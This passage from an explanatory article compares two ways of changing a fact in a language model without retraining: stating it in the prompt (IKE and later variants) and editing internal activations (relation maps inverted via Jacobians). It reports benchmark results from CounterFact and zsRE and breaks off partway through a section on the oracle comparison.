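# Telling a language model a new fact in the prompt, compared with writing the fact into its activations

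## What are the two ways of changing a fact without retraining the model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and stores many facts about the world in them. Some of those facts are wrong, and others go out of date. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match will probably still name Argentina as the champion. Retraining a large model every time a fact changes would cost far too much.

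Two methods change a model's answer without changing its weights. In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. An activation edit changes the internal vectors the model computes as it processes the prompt. Anyone who can prompt the model can use in-context editing. An activation edit requires access to the model's internals, but it lets the experimenter control exactly which part of the computation changes.

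### Facts as triples

Researchers who study either method usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. The running example, (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). To test whether a model holds this fact, an experimenter turns the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, "Miles Davis plays the", and checks which word the model rates most probable next. An edit supplies a new object, o*, which in this example is guitar.

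A triple has a direction, from its subject to its object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact with Seattle as the subject, so changing both takes two edits.

### What happens inside the model

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for instance, becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Two older models appear in much of this research: GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion. The vector of a token at a given layer is its hidden vector, or activation. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the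 hidden vector of token $i$ at layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part and $m$ that of its MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own). Each layer only ever adds to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays until another cancels it. This is part of why activation edits are feasible at all. An experimenter who adds a vector to the stream performs the same operation that every layer performs.

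Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to put on that token and every earlier one, then copies over a weighted mix of their information. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers treat the MLP as a memory in which a pattern for "Miles Davis" retrieves information associated with him. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

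*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) works through an idealized example about Michael Jordan. One attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP there combines the two names into a representation of one person and adds the concept of basketball. Another head copies that concept to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

### Why the last token of the name matters

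In models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The token "Miles" can't attend to "Davis", so the last token of the name is the first position where the whole name is available.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured what information collects at the subject's last token. They converted hidden vectors into scores over the vocabulary, took the 50 top-scoring words, and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they checked. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the list included "piano", "wrote" and "violin". When they cancelled the early MLP contributions at that position in GPT-2 XL, the share fell by about 88%, compared with less than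 30% when they cancelled the attention contributions. They then blocked the end of the sentence from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. So the early MLPs add information about the subject, and later attention extracts the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

Meng, Bau and colleagues had found the same position with a different method, causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, then again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden vector to its value from the first run. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The subject representation is the hidden vector at the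 last token of the subject's name, at some chosen layer. Most of the activation edits in later sections act on it.

The decisive token is not always the last one in the subject. It is "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models and found that GPT and LLaMA models fit the account above. In Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs do, though still at the last subject token. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe the account as canonical but refine it: several mechanisms contribute to recall at once, at the subject, the relation and the end of the sentence, and their contributions add up.

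### The running example, changed twice

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, such as the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines it in a way experimenters can use directly, as whatever the model answers when asked the question with no context. Contextual knowledge is what the current prompt supplies. The two can conflict, and Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned.

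In-context editing creates such a disagreement on purpose. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Miles Davis plays the guitar. Miles Davis plays the" and hopes that the next word is "guitar". *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the method as adding to the prompt while leaving the parameters unchanged. Every later token can attend to the added sentence, so an attention head can copy "guitar" from it. However, the weights still encode the fact that Davis plays the trumpet, and the model may still answer "trumpet".

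For the activation edit, the prompt is just "Miles Davis plays the", with no mention of guitars. The experimenter runs the model to a chosen layer, replaces the subject representation **s** at "Davis" with **s** + Δ**s**, and lets the run continue. To find Δ**s**, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues take a second musician, Cat Stevens, for whom the model predicts "guitar". They use a relation map, an affine approximation of how the model gets from subject to object, to convert the difference between "guitar" and "trumpet" into a difference between subjects, which they add to the representation of Miles Davis. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) describes a related method, REMEDI, which learns to turn a phrase such as "plays the oboe" into a vector and adds it to the representation of a single token at a single layer.

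A weight edit changes the model's parameters, so the new fact stays in place for every later prompt. A sentence in the prompt or a change to an activation vector lasts for only one run.

ROME and MEMIT are the usual examples of weight edits. ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues, treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as a store of keys and values. It takes the model's internal pattern for the subject as the key, searches for a value vector that makes the model answer with o*, and changes the matrix just enough that the key retrieves that value. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to several layers and many facts. Their version, MEMIT, wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, and the model then gave the intended answer for 96.7% of them. Weight edits and activation edits are less distinct than their names suggest, because MEMIT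 starts with an activation edit. It first finds a vector that produces the new answer when substituted for the subject representation, then adjusts the weights so that the model produces roughly that vector on its own.

### What a baseline is for

Suppose an activation edit makes a model say "guitar" nine times in ten. To judge that result, we need to know how often the model would say "guitar" if someone simply put the fact in the prompt. Experimenters find out by running a simpler procedure, called a baseline, alongside the new one. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that control models through their internals, includes two baselines, one with no intervention and one with the desired behaviour written into the prompt as an instruction.

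In the REMEDI experiments, the benefit of editing activations depends heavily on what the edit is compared with. GPT-J had to pick a person's occupation from 28 candidates. Given only a first name, it was right 5% of the time. REMEDI turned a sentence from the person's biography into a vector and added it to the model's representation of the name, which raised accuracy by 61 points to 66%. But when Hernandez, Li and Andreas put the same sentence into the prompt as ordinary text, GPT-J scored 55%, so the edit's advantage over prompting was only 11 points. The edit also required 5,000 training examples, which prompting did not. Using both methods together raised accuracy to 71%.

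Prompting works better than changing a model's internals in some tests but not in others. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), prompting beat several internal methods when models had to judge how alike things are in kind, but showed no such benefit for aligning models with human judgments of size. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best activation methods beat prompting on several models. Both papers are about behaviour in general rather than single facts. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of changing facts: AlphaEdit, which edits the weights, and SCR, which retrieves relevant statements and places them in the prompt. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR scored 84.8 on reliability, the rate at which edited facts come out as intended, and AlphaEdit scored 74.0. SCR also took about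 twice as long to answer each question.

A successful edit can also help show how the model represents facts, even if stating the fact in the prompt works better in practice. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues edit Miles Davis's vector to test whether their affine function describes how the model gets from Davis to trumpet. If it does, inverting the function should give the change to the vector that makes the model produce guitar instead. A prompt cannot test this, because it can change many vectors in many layers in ways that nobody has specified.

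A successful edit shows that a particular change can produce an answer, but showing that the model normally produces the answer that way takes further evidence. Geva and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and co-authors, who changed facts by editing weights in places other than those where localization methods had suggested the facts were stored.

### CounterFact and the three standard measures

Much of the evidence on fact editing uses CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for ROME. Every record contains a false fact to be taught to the model. They chose false facts because earlier benchmarks often tested new answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, which makes editing look easier than it is. One record changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes a sentence to complete ("The headquarters of Gazi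 University is in"), two rewordings of it, and ten sentences about other organizations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which the model should still place in Ankara. It also has open-ended prompts, such as one about restaurants around the university, to test whether the model mentions Glasgow in free text.

The three main scores follow from this design. For the running example they come out like this:

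| Measure | What it checks | Test question | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The target answer changes | Miles Davis plays the … | guitar is more probable than trumpet |
| Generality | The change survives rewording | What instrument does Miles Davis play? | guitar is more probable than trumpet |
| Specificity | Unrelated answers stay the same | Louis Armstrong plays the … | trumpet is more probable than guitar |

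An editing method has to do well on all three measures, because it is easy to score well on one at the expense of another. Plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL on the new fact scored 100% on efficacy and 87.9% on generality, but specificity fell to 40.4%, from 78.1% in the unedited model. In effect, the training also changed the instrument of many other trumpeters to the guitar. ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generality and 75.4% on specificity.

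CounterFact has a fairly low pass mark. The new object only has to be more probable than the old one, so a model that would actually say "piano" can still pass. Even unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on efficacy by this rule. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues require the new object to be the model's top answer, so percentages under the two rules are not directly comparable.

Specificity also means something different for each method. A weight edit is present in every prompt, so it can easily change what the model says about Louis Armstrong. A sentence about Miles Davis can do this only when it is in the same prompt. An activation edit at the token "Davis" isn't applied to a prompt that mentions only Armstrong, so a perfect score on that test would be very little evidence that the edit is specific. It is more informative to check other facts about Davis. His birthplace, Alton, Illinois, should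 stay the same when his instrument changes, while facts that depend on the trumpet should change too (the ripple effects of an edit). The three scores in the table measure neither.

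## How is a new fact given to a model in its prompt?

The shortest prompt for the running example states the new fact and then gives the sentence to complete:

> Miles Davis plays the guitar. Miles Davis plays the

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, tested this bare prefix on 2,000 CounterFact records with GPT-J. The new object became more probable than the old one in 99.7% of cases, and in 91.0% when the question was reworded. But if the sentence about Miles Davis stays in the prompt and the question is about Louis Armstrong, the model often prefers "guitar" for him as well. Specificity, which measures how well the model avoids such errors, fell from 83.2% without the edit to 37.9% with it. OPT-175B, a much larger Meta model with 175 billion weights, scored 32.3%.

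Newer models have the same problem. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, used the plain statement as a baseline on GPT-J, Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Specificity on CounterFact was between 37% and 53%. They also used zsRE, a question-answering dataset whose unrelated questions differ from the edit in both subject and relation. Accuracy on those questions fell by 2 points in GPT-J and rose by 3 to 5 points in the other three models. Over-copying therefore seems to be worst on questions that closely resemble the edit.

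Some experimenters follow the fact with an instruction. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, would start the prompt with "Miles Davis plays the guitar" and then add, "Please apply this information to the following sentence instead of the actual facts." They would then tell the model to answer in one token and end with an unfinished sentence about Davis.

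### The "Imagine that" prefix

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, present the new fact as a supposition. For the running example their template gives:

> Imagine that the guitar would have been the instrument that Miles Davis plays. Miles Davis plays the

The prompt opens this way because a false statement can contradict what the model has stored. The second half of the first sentence comes from a phrase such as "the mother of" followed by the subject's name. Someone has to write this phrase by hand for each of the 54 relations in the benchmark.

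Cohen and colleagues ran the prompt on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), LLaMA (7 billion) and GPT-3, where it carried edits through to related facts better than the weight edits they tested. They left out GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits qualified for the test on those models. An edit qualified only if the model generated the new object and already knew the related facts. These conditions are much harder to meet than the one behind the 99.7% for GPT-J above, so the two figures do not show that "Imagine that" works worse than a plain statement.

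### IKE: showing the model when to use the fact

Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent over-copying with In-context Knowledge Editing (IKE), which puts demonstrations of other edits in the prompt before the new fact. Let $f$ be the new fact, $C$ the demonstrations and $x$ the question. If $x$ concerns the edited fact, the aim is to maximize $P(o^* \mid x, f, C)$, the probability of the new answer $o^*$. If it does not, the aim is to keep $P(y \mid x, f, C)$ close to $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer $y$ without any edit.

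Every demonstration has the same form: a new fact, a question or sentence, and the right answer given that fact. There are three kinds. The musicians in these examples are chosen for illustration, and all the "new facts" are false:

| Kind | Text in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | New Fact: Chet Baker plays the piano. Prompt: Chet Baker plays the piano. | Repeat the new object when the question matches the fact (efficacy) |
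| Update | New Fact: Dizzy Gillespie plays the violin. Prompt: The instrument of Dizzy Gillespie is the violin. | Use the new object after a rewording (generality) |
| Retain | New Fact: Clifford Brown plays the drums. Prompt: Louis Armstrong plays the trumpet. | Ignore the new fact when the question is about someone else (specificity) |
| The edit itself | New Fact: Miles Davis plays the guitar. Prompt: Miles Davis plays the | The model completes this line |

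A full IKE prompt has 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain demonstrations, 32 in all. They come from the CounterFact records outside the test set. A small language model, the sentence encoder, turns each record, including its old and new answers, into a vector. It does the same for the edit, and a search picks the 32 records whose vectors are closest in direction to the edit's (the highest cosine similarity). The closest matches go last, next to the edit. Youssef and colleagues print one complete prompt, which changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. All of its demonstrations are about people's languages, and most of the new facts are about French people.

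Zheng and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are their results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Prompt | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| Bare prefix | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE, 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without copy | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| IKE without update | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
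| IKE without retain | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| IKE with randomly chosen demonstrations | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 |

The copy demonstrations hardly matter, since the model copies readily without them. The retain demonstrations matter most. Without them, IKE has lower specificity than the bare prefix, presumably because copying gives the right answer in every remaining example. Choosing the demonstrations at random instead of by nearest-neighbour search lowers specificity about half as much as removing the retain demonstrations, probably because a retain example about an unrelated topic does little to keep the model's answer about Louis Armstrong's trumpet from changing. The order of the demonstrations makes little difference.

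These were strong results in 2023 for a method that changes no weights. IKE's overall score on GPT-J, the harmonic mean of the three measures, was 89.6, just below ROME's 91.5. IKE also did better on larger models. On OPT-175B, its generality reached 98.8% and its specificity 85.1%, close to the unedited model's 86.9%.

Zheng and colleagues also checked other facts about the edited subject, which the three standard measures leave out. They took the ratio of the new object's probability in the edited relation to its average probability in sentences about the same subject and other relations. A ratio near 1 means that the model has come to associate Davis with guitars whatever the question. The ratio fell below 1.1 for 24.1% of ROME's edits, 1.7% of IKE's and 1.0% of edits made with the bare prefix. Stating a fact in the prompt thus seems to tie the new object to the right relation quite well,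 even without demonstrations, and the errors mostly concern other subjects.

CounterFact's short, uniform sentences make the task easier than it would be in practice. In 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-line fact with a longer Wikipedia passage, altered to fit the new object. IKE then scored 75% on prompts about the edit and 73% on specificity. The passage without demonstrations scored 65% and 64%.

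### Compressing the demonstrations

An IKE prompt is long, and someone has to assemble a new one for every fact. Youssef and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with artificial tokens that they call persuasion tokens. For the running example, the prompt consists of an opening marker, "Miles Davis plays the guitar", a closing marker and then "Miles Davis plays the". Each marker is a run of one to ten new tokens. Training adjusts the vectors of these tokens so that the short prompt has the same effect as the long one. In symbols, it minimizes

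$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\left[P_{PT} \,\|\, P_{IKE}\right]$$

where $P_{PT}$ and $P_{IKE}$ are the model's probabilities for the next token after the short and the long prompt, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. For questions about other subjects, the target is the answer of the unedited model, so on those questions the tokens can do better than IKE. Training also includes prompts with other edits placed between the fact and the question, and prompts with markers but no fact, which should have no effect.

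Trained on 800 CounterFact records and tested on 1,000, the tokens matched IKE on efficacy and generality and beat it on specificity. They scored 84.0% on specificity with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.8% for IKE, and 88.6% with Llama3-8B, compared with 84.4%. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because Youssef and colleagues report the best marker length for each measure separately. But a single length does nearly as well. With seven tokens per marker, Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% on efficacy, 99.0% on generality and 84.0% on specificity.

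The average prompt shrank from 959 tokens to 58, and the time per edit fell from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. Training took about 15.5 hours, and by the paper's calculation it takes about 398,000 uses to save that much time. Training also requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary prompting does not.

### Learning which demonstrations to include

IKE uses the same mix of demonstrations for every edit, but the right mix varies. With too few retain examples, the model applies the new fact to other subjects, while too many can make it return to its stored answer. The kind of example also matters. In a case study from *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, IKE failed to change a location, probably because its retain examples included facts about languages. The paper's method, DR-IKE, trains a small network to pick the retain examples by reinforcement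 learning, which tries out prompts and rewards the network for those that work. In this case, DR-IKE chose only facts about locations, and the edit succeeded.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that DR-IKE rewards the wrong thing. Its reward depends only on whether the edit succeeds, so the network learns to throw out the retain examples. Their own method, MO-IKE, builds the prompt one step at a time. At each step the network adds a copy, update or retain demonstration or decides to stop. It then receives the reward

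$$r = E - \lambda_P (1 - P) - \lambda_N (1 - N)$$

where $E$ is 1 if the model gives the new answer, $P$ is 1 if it also does so after a rewording, and $N$ is 1 if it keeps the old answer for a neighbouring fact. Otherwise each is 0. Both penalty weights $\lambda$ are 1. For each edit the network tries eight prompts and shifts towards those that earn more than the group's average. The language model itself never changes.

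The table gives percentage scores for efficacy, generality and specificity on CounterFact. FactPrompt is a narrative prefix that Wang and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| FactPrompt | 55.3 / 25.7 / 34.3 | 91.0 / 75.3 / 31.3 |
| IKE | 78.0 / 68.0 / 52.0 | 98.7 / 94.7 / 46.3 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 / 77.0 / 34.7 | 99.3 / 96.0 / 30.0 |
| MO-IKE | 92.0 / 79.0 / 57.7 | 98.3 / 94.3 / 53.0 |

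In one example, the edit was meant to change the language of the animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French without changing that of Vladimir Smirnov, another Russian speaker. With IKE the model answered "Russian" for both men, and with DR-IKE it answered "French" for both. Only MO-IKE produced both correct answers, "French" for Ivanov-Vano and "Russian" for Smirnov.

Most of the gain must come from changes other than the new reward, probably from letting the network choose among all three kinds of demonstration. When Wang and colleagues removed both penalties, specificity on Llama-3.2-3B was still 50.0%, about 15 points above DR-IKE. Adjusting the penalty weights also doesn't trade reliability against specificity. Multiplying either weight by 100 left specificity at exactly 57.7%. Choosing the demonstrations takes about 0.8 seconds per question, while answering takes only 0.1.

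Scores from different papers are hard to compare. MO-IKE reached 88.0% efficacy on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Youssef and colleagues measured 100% for ordinary IKE on Llama3-8B. Differences in prompts and model versions may affect the scores as much as the method does.

### Length, retrieval and persistence

Text in a prompt uses up some of the limited number of tokens a model can accept. Zheng and colleagues could fit only 16 demonstrations into GPT-2 XL, which accepts 1,024 tokens. A full IKE prompt takes 959 tokens per edit, so a model with a limit of 2,048 can fit two. Recent models accept far longer prompts, but they still have to process the whole prompt for every question.

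More edits also cause more interference. Youssef and colleagues placed up to 100 other edits between the relevant one and the question. With seven tokens per marker, efficacy on Llama3-8B stayed at 100%, but specificity fell from 89.5% to 74.8%. GPT-J looks steadier than this in their summary because the summary combines the best scores of different marker lengths. In the detailed results, with 100 edits in between, only one-token markers still worked on GPT-J. With three or more tokens per marker, efficacy was between 17.5% and 20.5%, about the same as with no edit. A likely explanation is that the longer markers pushed the relevant fact beyond the 2,048 tokens that GPT-J can take in.

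Jung and colleagues tested IKE on zsRE with one edit and with ten. Reliability stayed above 99%, generality fell from 84.9% to 77.9%, and locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay exactly the same, rose from 65.6% to 69.5%. A test with ten edits is little evidence of how IKE handles hundreds. The low locality is more informative because it appeared even with a single edit. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar locality of 64.1% for IKE on Llama-2-7B.

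The usual remedy for both problems is to store the edits outside the model and put only the relevant ones in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues proposed this for IKE, and Jung and colleagues built LightEdit, which works this way. LightEdit fetches the five stored facts most similar to the question, and a trained classifier labels each one as relevant or irrelevant. If none is relevant, the model receives the question without any edits. Otherwise LightEdit adds the relevant facts to the prompt and lowers the score of the old answer's first token, in proportion to how strongly the model favoured it before the edit.

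After 1,000 edits on zsRE, LightEdit scored 95.4% on reliability, 94.8% on generality and 99.7% on locality. Without the selector, locality was 46.1%. So LightEdit protects unrelated answers mainly by keeping the new fact out of the prompts for those questions, whereas IKE includes the fact and tries to teach the model to ignore it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses a similar method for models that handle images, with a routing step that decides whether a stored edit applies.

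The answer then depends on finding the right fact. LightEdit's selector was right about relevance in all the zsRE test cases but in only 83% of those from CounterFact. If it misses the relevant edit, the model gives its old answer, and if it lets an irrelevant one through, the answer can be absurd. Jung and colleagues asked RECIPE, an earlier retrieval-based system, who created Microsoft's ASP.NET MVC Framework. The search had returned an edit that moved the charity WaterAid's headquarters to the Netherlands, and RECIPE answered "Netherlands".

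An in-context edit also ends when its text leaves the prompt. This is a serious drawback for a lasting correction, because another system has to store the fact and supply it every time. But the edit is easy to undo, and older versions of a fact can stay available alongside newer ones. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-J a series of dated facts, such as the US president in 2010, 2017 and 2021, and then asked about the earliest. IKE kept the whole series in the prompt, and the right answer retained 88.0% of the probability it had when only the first fact had been given. ROME wrote each fact into the weights in turn, and the right answer retained 0.08%.

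### How the aim differs from retrieval-augmented generation

An in-context editing system that looks up stored text and adds it to the prompt closely resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives documents relevant to the question. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by their aims. RAG supplements what the model knows, while in-context editing has to override one fact and leave the others unchanged, including very similar ones. A RAG system succeeds if it finds a good document about Miles Davis, and no one checks whether that document also changes the model's answer about Louis Armstrong.

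Wang and colleagues tested the distinction by applying RAG-RL, a retriever trained on ordinary question answering, to CounterFact with Qwen-2.5-7B. Its efficacy was 83.0%, but its specificity was only 8.0%, compared with 60.0% for MO-IKE. The model often refused to answer when the retrieved text contradicted what it had stored. RAG-RL had never been trained for this task, so the result shows that a retriever built for one aim can fail badly at the other, but not that the two methods work differently inside the model.

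Some researchers don't distinguish in-context editing from retrieval. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), both about weight edits, class IKE with retrieval methods and leave it out of their comparisons because it changes no parameters. This is a fair description of how IKE works, especially when the edits are kept in an external store. The difference in aim still matters for evaluation, because an in-context edit must pass specificity tests that an ordinary RAG system is not given.

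## How is a fact written into a model's activations?

The hard part of an activation edit is finding the right change. A hidden vector in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, and nothing indicates which of them relate to musical instruments.

Relation maps and linear relational concepts derive the change to the activations from how the model processes other musicians. REMEDI, SAKE and MEGA derive it from text that states the new fact, so they depend on prompting more than they first appear to.

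### Building a relation map

When GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the", it starts from the subject representation **s** at some layer and ends with a final-layer vector **o**, from which it predicts the next word. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues write this as **o** = F(**s**, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. F includes many layers of attention and MLPs, so it is generally far from linear. They hypothesize that for a single relation, a much simpler function gives nearly the same result.

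They build that function from derivatives. For an ordinary curve, the slope at a point gives the straight line that fits best nearby. For a function from vectors to vectors, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the j-th number of **o** changes as the k-th number of **s** changes. Near a known subject **s**₀,

$$F(\mathbf{s}, c) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_0, c) + J(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0)$$

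An approximation around one musician might not work for others, so they average eight of them. For "plays the instrument", the steps are:

1. Choose eight musicians and their instruments, such as Carol Jantsch and the tuba.
2. For each musician, write a prompt that states the other seven facts and ends with an unfinished sentence about this one. The seven facts make the model more likely to answer with an instrument.
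3. Run the model on each prompt, record the subject representation **s**ᵢ and the output **o**ᵢ, and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at **s**ᵢ.
4. Average the slopes and the offsets:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(\mathbf{s}_i, c_i) - J_i\,\mathbf{s}_i\right]$$

The relation map is then

$$\mathrm{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W \mathbf{s} + b$$

The number β makes the map steeper. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues found that W usually underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for the sports that athletes play, and 4.2 times for capital cities. They attributed this to layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the model, so that W can have the right direction but the wrong size. They set β once for each model, at 2.25 for GPT-J. Averaged over all 47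 relations, this raised the share of cases where the map's top word matched the model's own from 43% to 59%.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rebuilt these maps on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and explain β in another way. They rearrange the map as

$$\beta W\mathbf{s} + b_\beta = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(\mathbf{s}_i) + \beta J_i(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_i)\right]$$

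The first term is the average output for the eight examples and is the same for every subject. At β = 1 this term dominates, so the map gives much the same instrument for everyone. A larger β strengthens the second term, the only one that depends on the subject. The rearrangement holds only if the offset also contains β, which it does in their version but not in the original. They choose β separately for each relation, from six values between 0.5 and 5.

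The relation map's matrix has almost 17 million entries, but it can be estimated from eight examples because each one supplies a Jacobian. A Jacobian gives the output's response to a small change in any direction, so even one fills the whole matrix. Linear regression has only eight pairs of vectors to work from, and it did worse than the relation map when Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues fitted it to the same number of examples. For most relations, the results stopped improving after about five examples. The wording of the prompt hardly mattered, and edits succeeded 90% of the time with each of three templates for "plays the sport".

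*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) instead describes training W and b on 80% of a relation's subjects and testing them on the other 20%. This takes far more facts than computing a Jacobian. A trained map can also pick up information in the subject representation that the model doesn't use when it answers. A Jacobian comes from the model's own computation, so it is a better starting point for an edit.

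### Inverting the map

Suppose the map is accurate for both Miles Davis and the guitarist Cat Stevens. If **s**′ and **o**′ are the vectors for Cat Stevens, then

$$\mathbf{o} = \beta W\mathbf{s} + b, \qquad \mathbf{o}' = \beta W\mathbf{s}' + b$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes b and leaves **o**′ − **o** = βW(**s**′ − **s**). The change that would turn the trumpeter's vector into the guitarist's is therefore

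$$\mathbf{s}' - \mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{\beta}W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues make two adjustments before they use this formula. They drop the factor 1/β, because larger edits work better, and they replace the inverse with a low-rank pseudoinverse W†:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^\dagger(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

In GPT-J, dropping 1/β makes the edit 2.25 times as long as the length given by the map. The edit therefore takes its direction from the map, but its length is a practical choice.

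A case with two dimensions shows why the pseudoinverse helps. Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output responds strongly to the first number of the subject vector (slope 2) and barely to the second (slope 0.1). The full inverse divides each part of the wanted change, (2, 0.3), by the corresponding slope, so the edit is (2/2, 0.3/0.1) = (1, 3). The rank-one pseudoinverse keeps only the stronger direction, so its edit is (1, 0).

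The rank-one edit, (1, 0), produces most of the wanted change with a vector less than a third as long as the full inverse's (1, 3). Multiplying W by (1, 3) gives exactly the wanted change, (2, 0.3), while (1, 0) gives (2, 0). But the missing 0.3 may have nothing to do with instruments, since the outputs for two musicians differ in many small ways. The slope of 0.1 is also only an estimate. If the true slope were 0.2, the second number would need to change by 1.5 instead of 3. Dividing by a small slope magnifies both kinds of error, so the full inverse's edit lies mostly in a direction that has little influence on the instrument but could still disturb other things the vector encodes about Davis.

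A real W isn't diagonal, but singular value decomposition finds coordinates in which it acts as if it were. It pairs each input direction with an output direction, and the singular value is the strength of their connection. A pseudoinverse of rank 198 inverts the 198 largest singular values and ignores the rest. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues used this rank for "plays the instrument" in GPT-J, with the subject representation from layer 9. For each relation, they searched for the layer and rank that made edits work best. Edits improved up to a rank of about 256 and then got worse, while the map predicted the model's answers equally well throughout. This fits the explanation above, because small singular values do little harm when the map runs forwards but a lot when it runs backwards.

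Without the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet in his band". When Δ**s** was added at "Davis", the model continued with "guitar live with his band".

### The oracle comparison

In the paper's main test of causality, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues compare their edit with three other vectors that could take the place of Davis's:

- **s**′, the subject representation of Cat Stevens. They call this the oracle.
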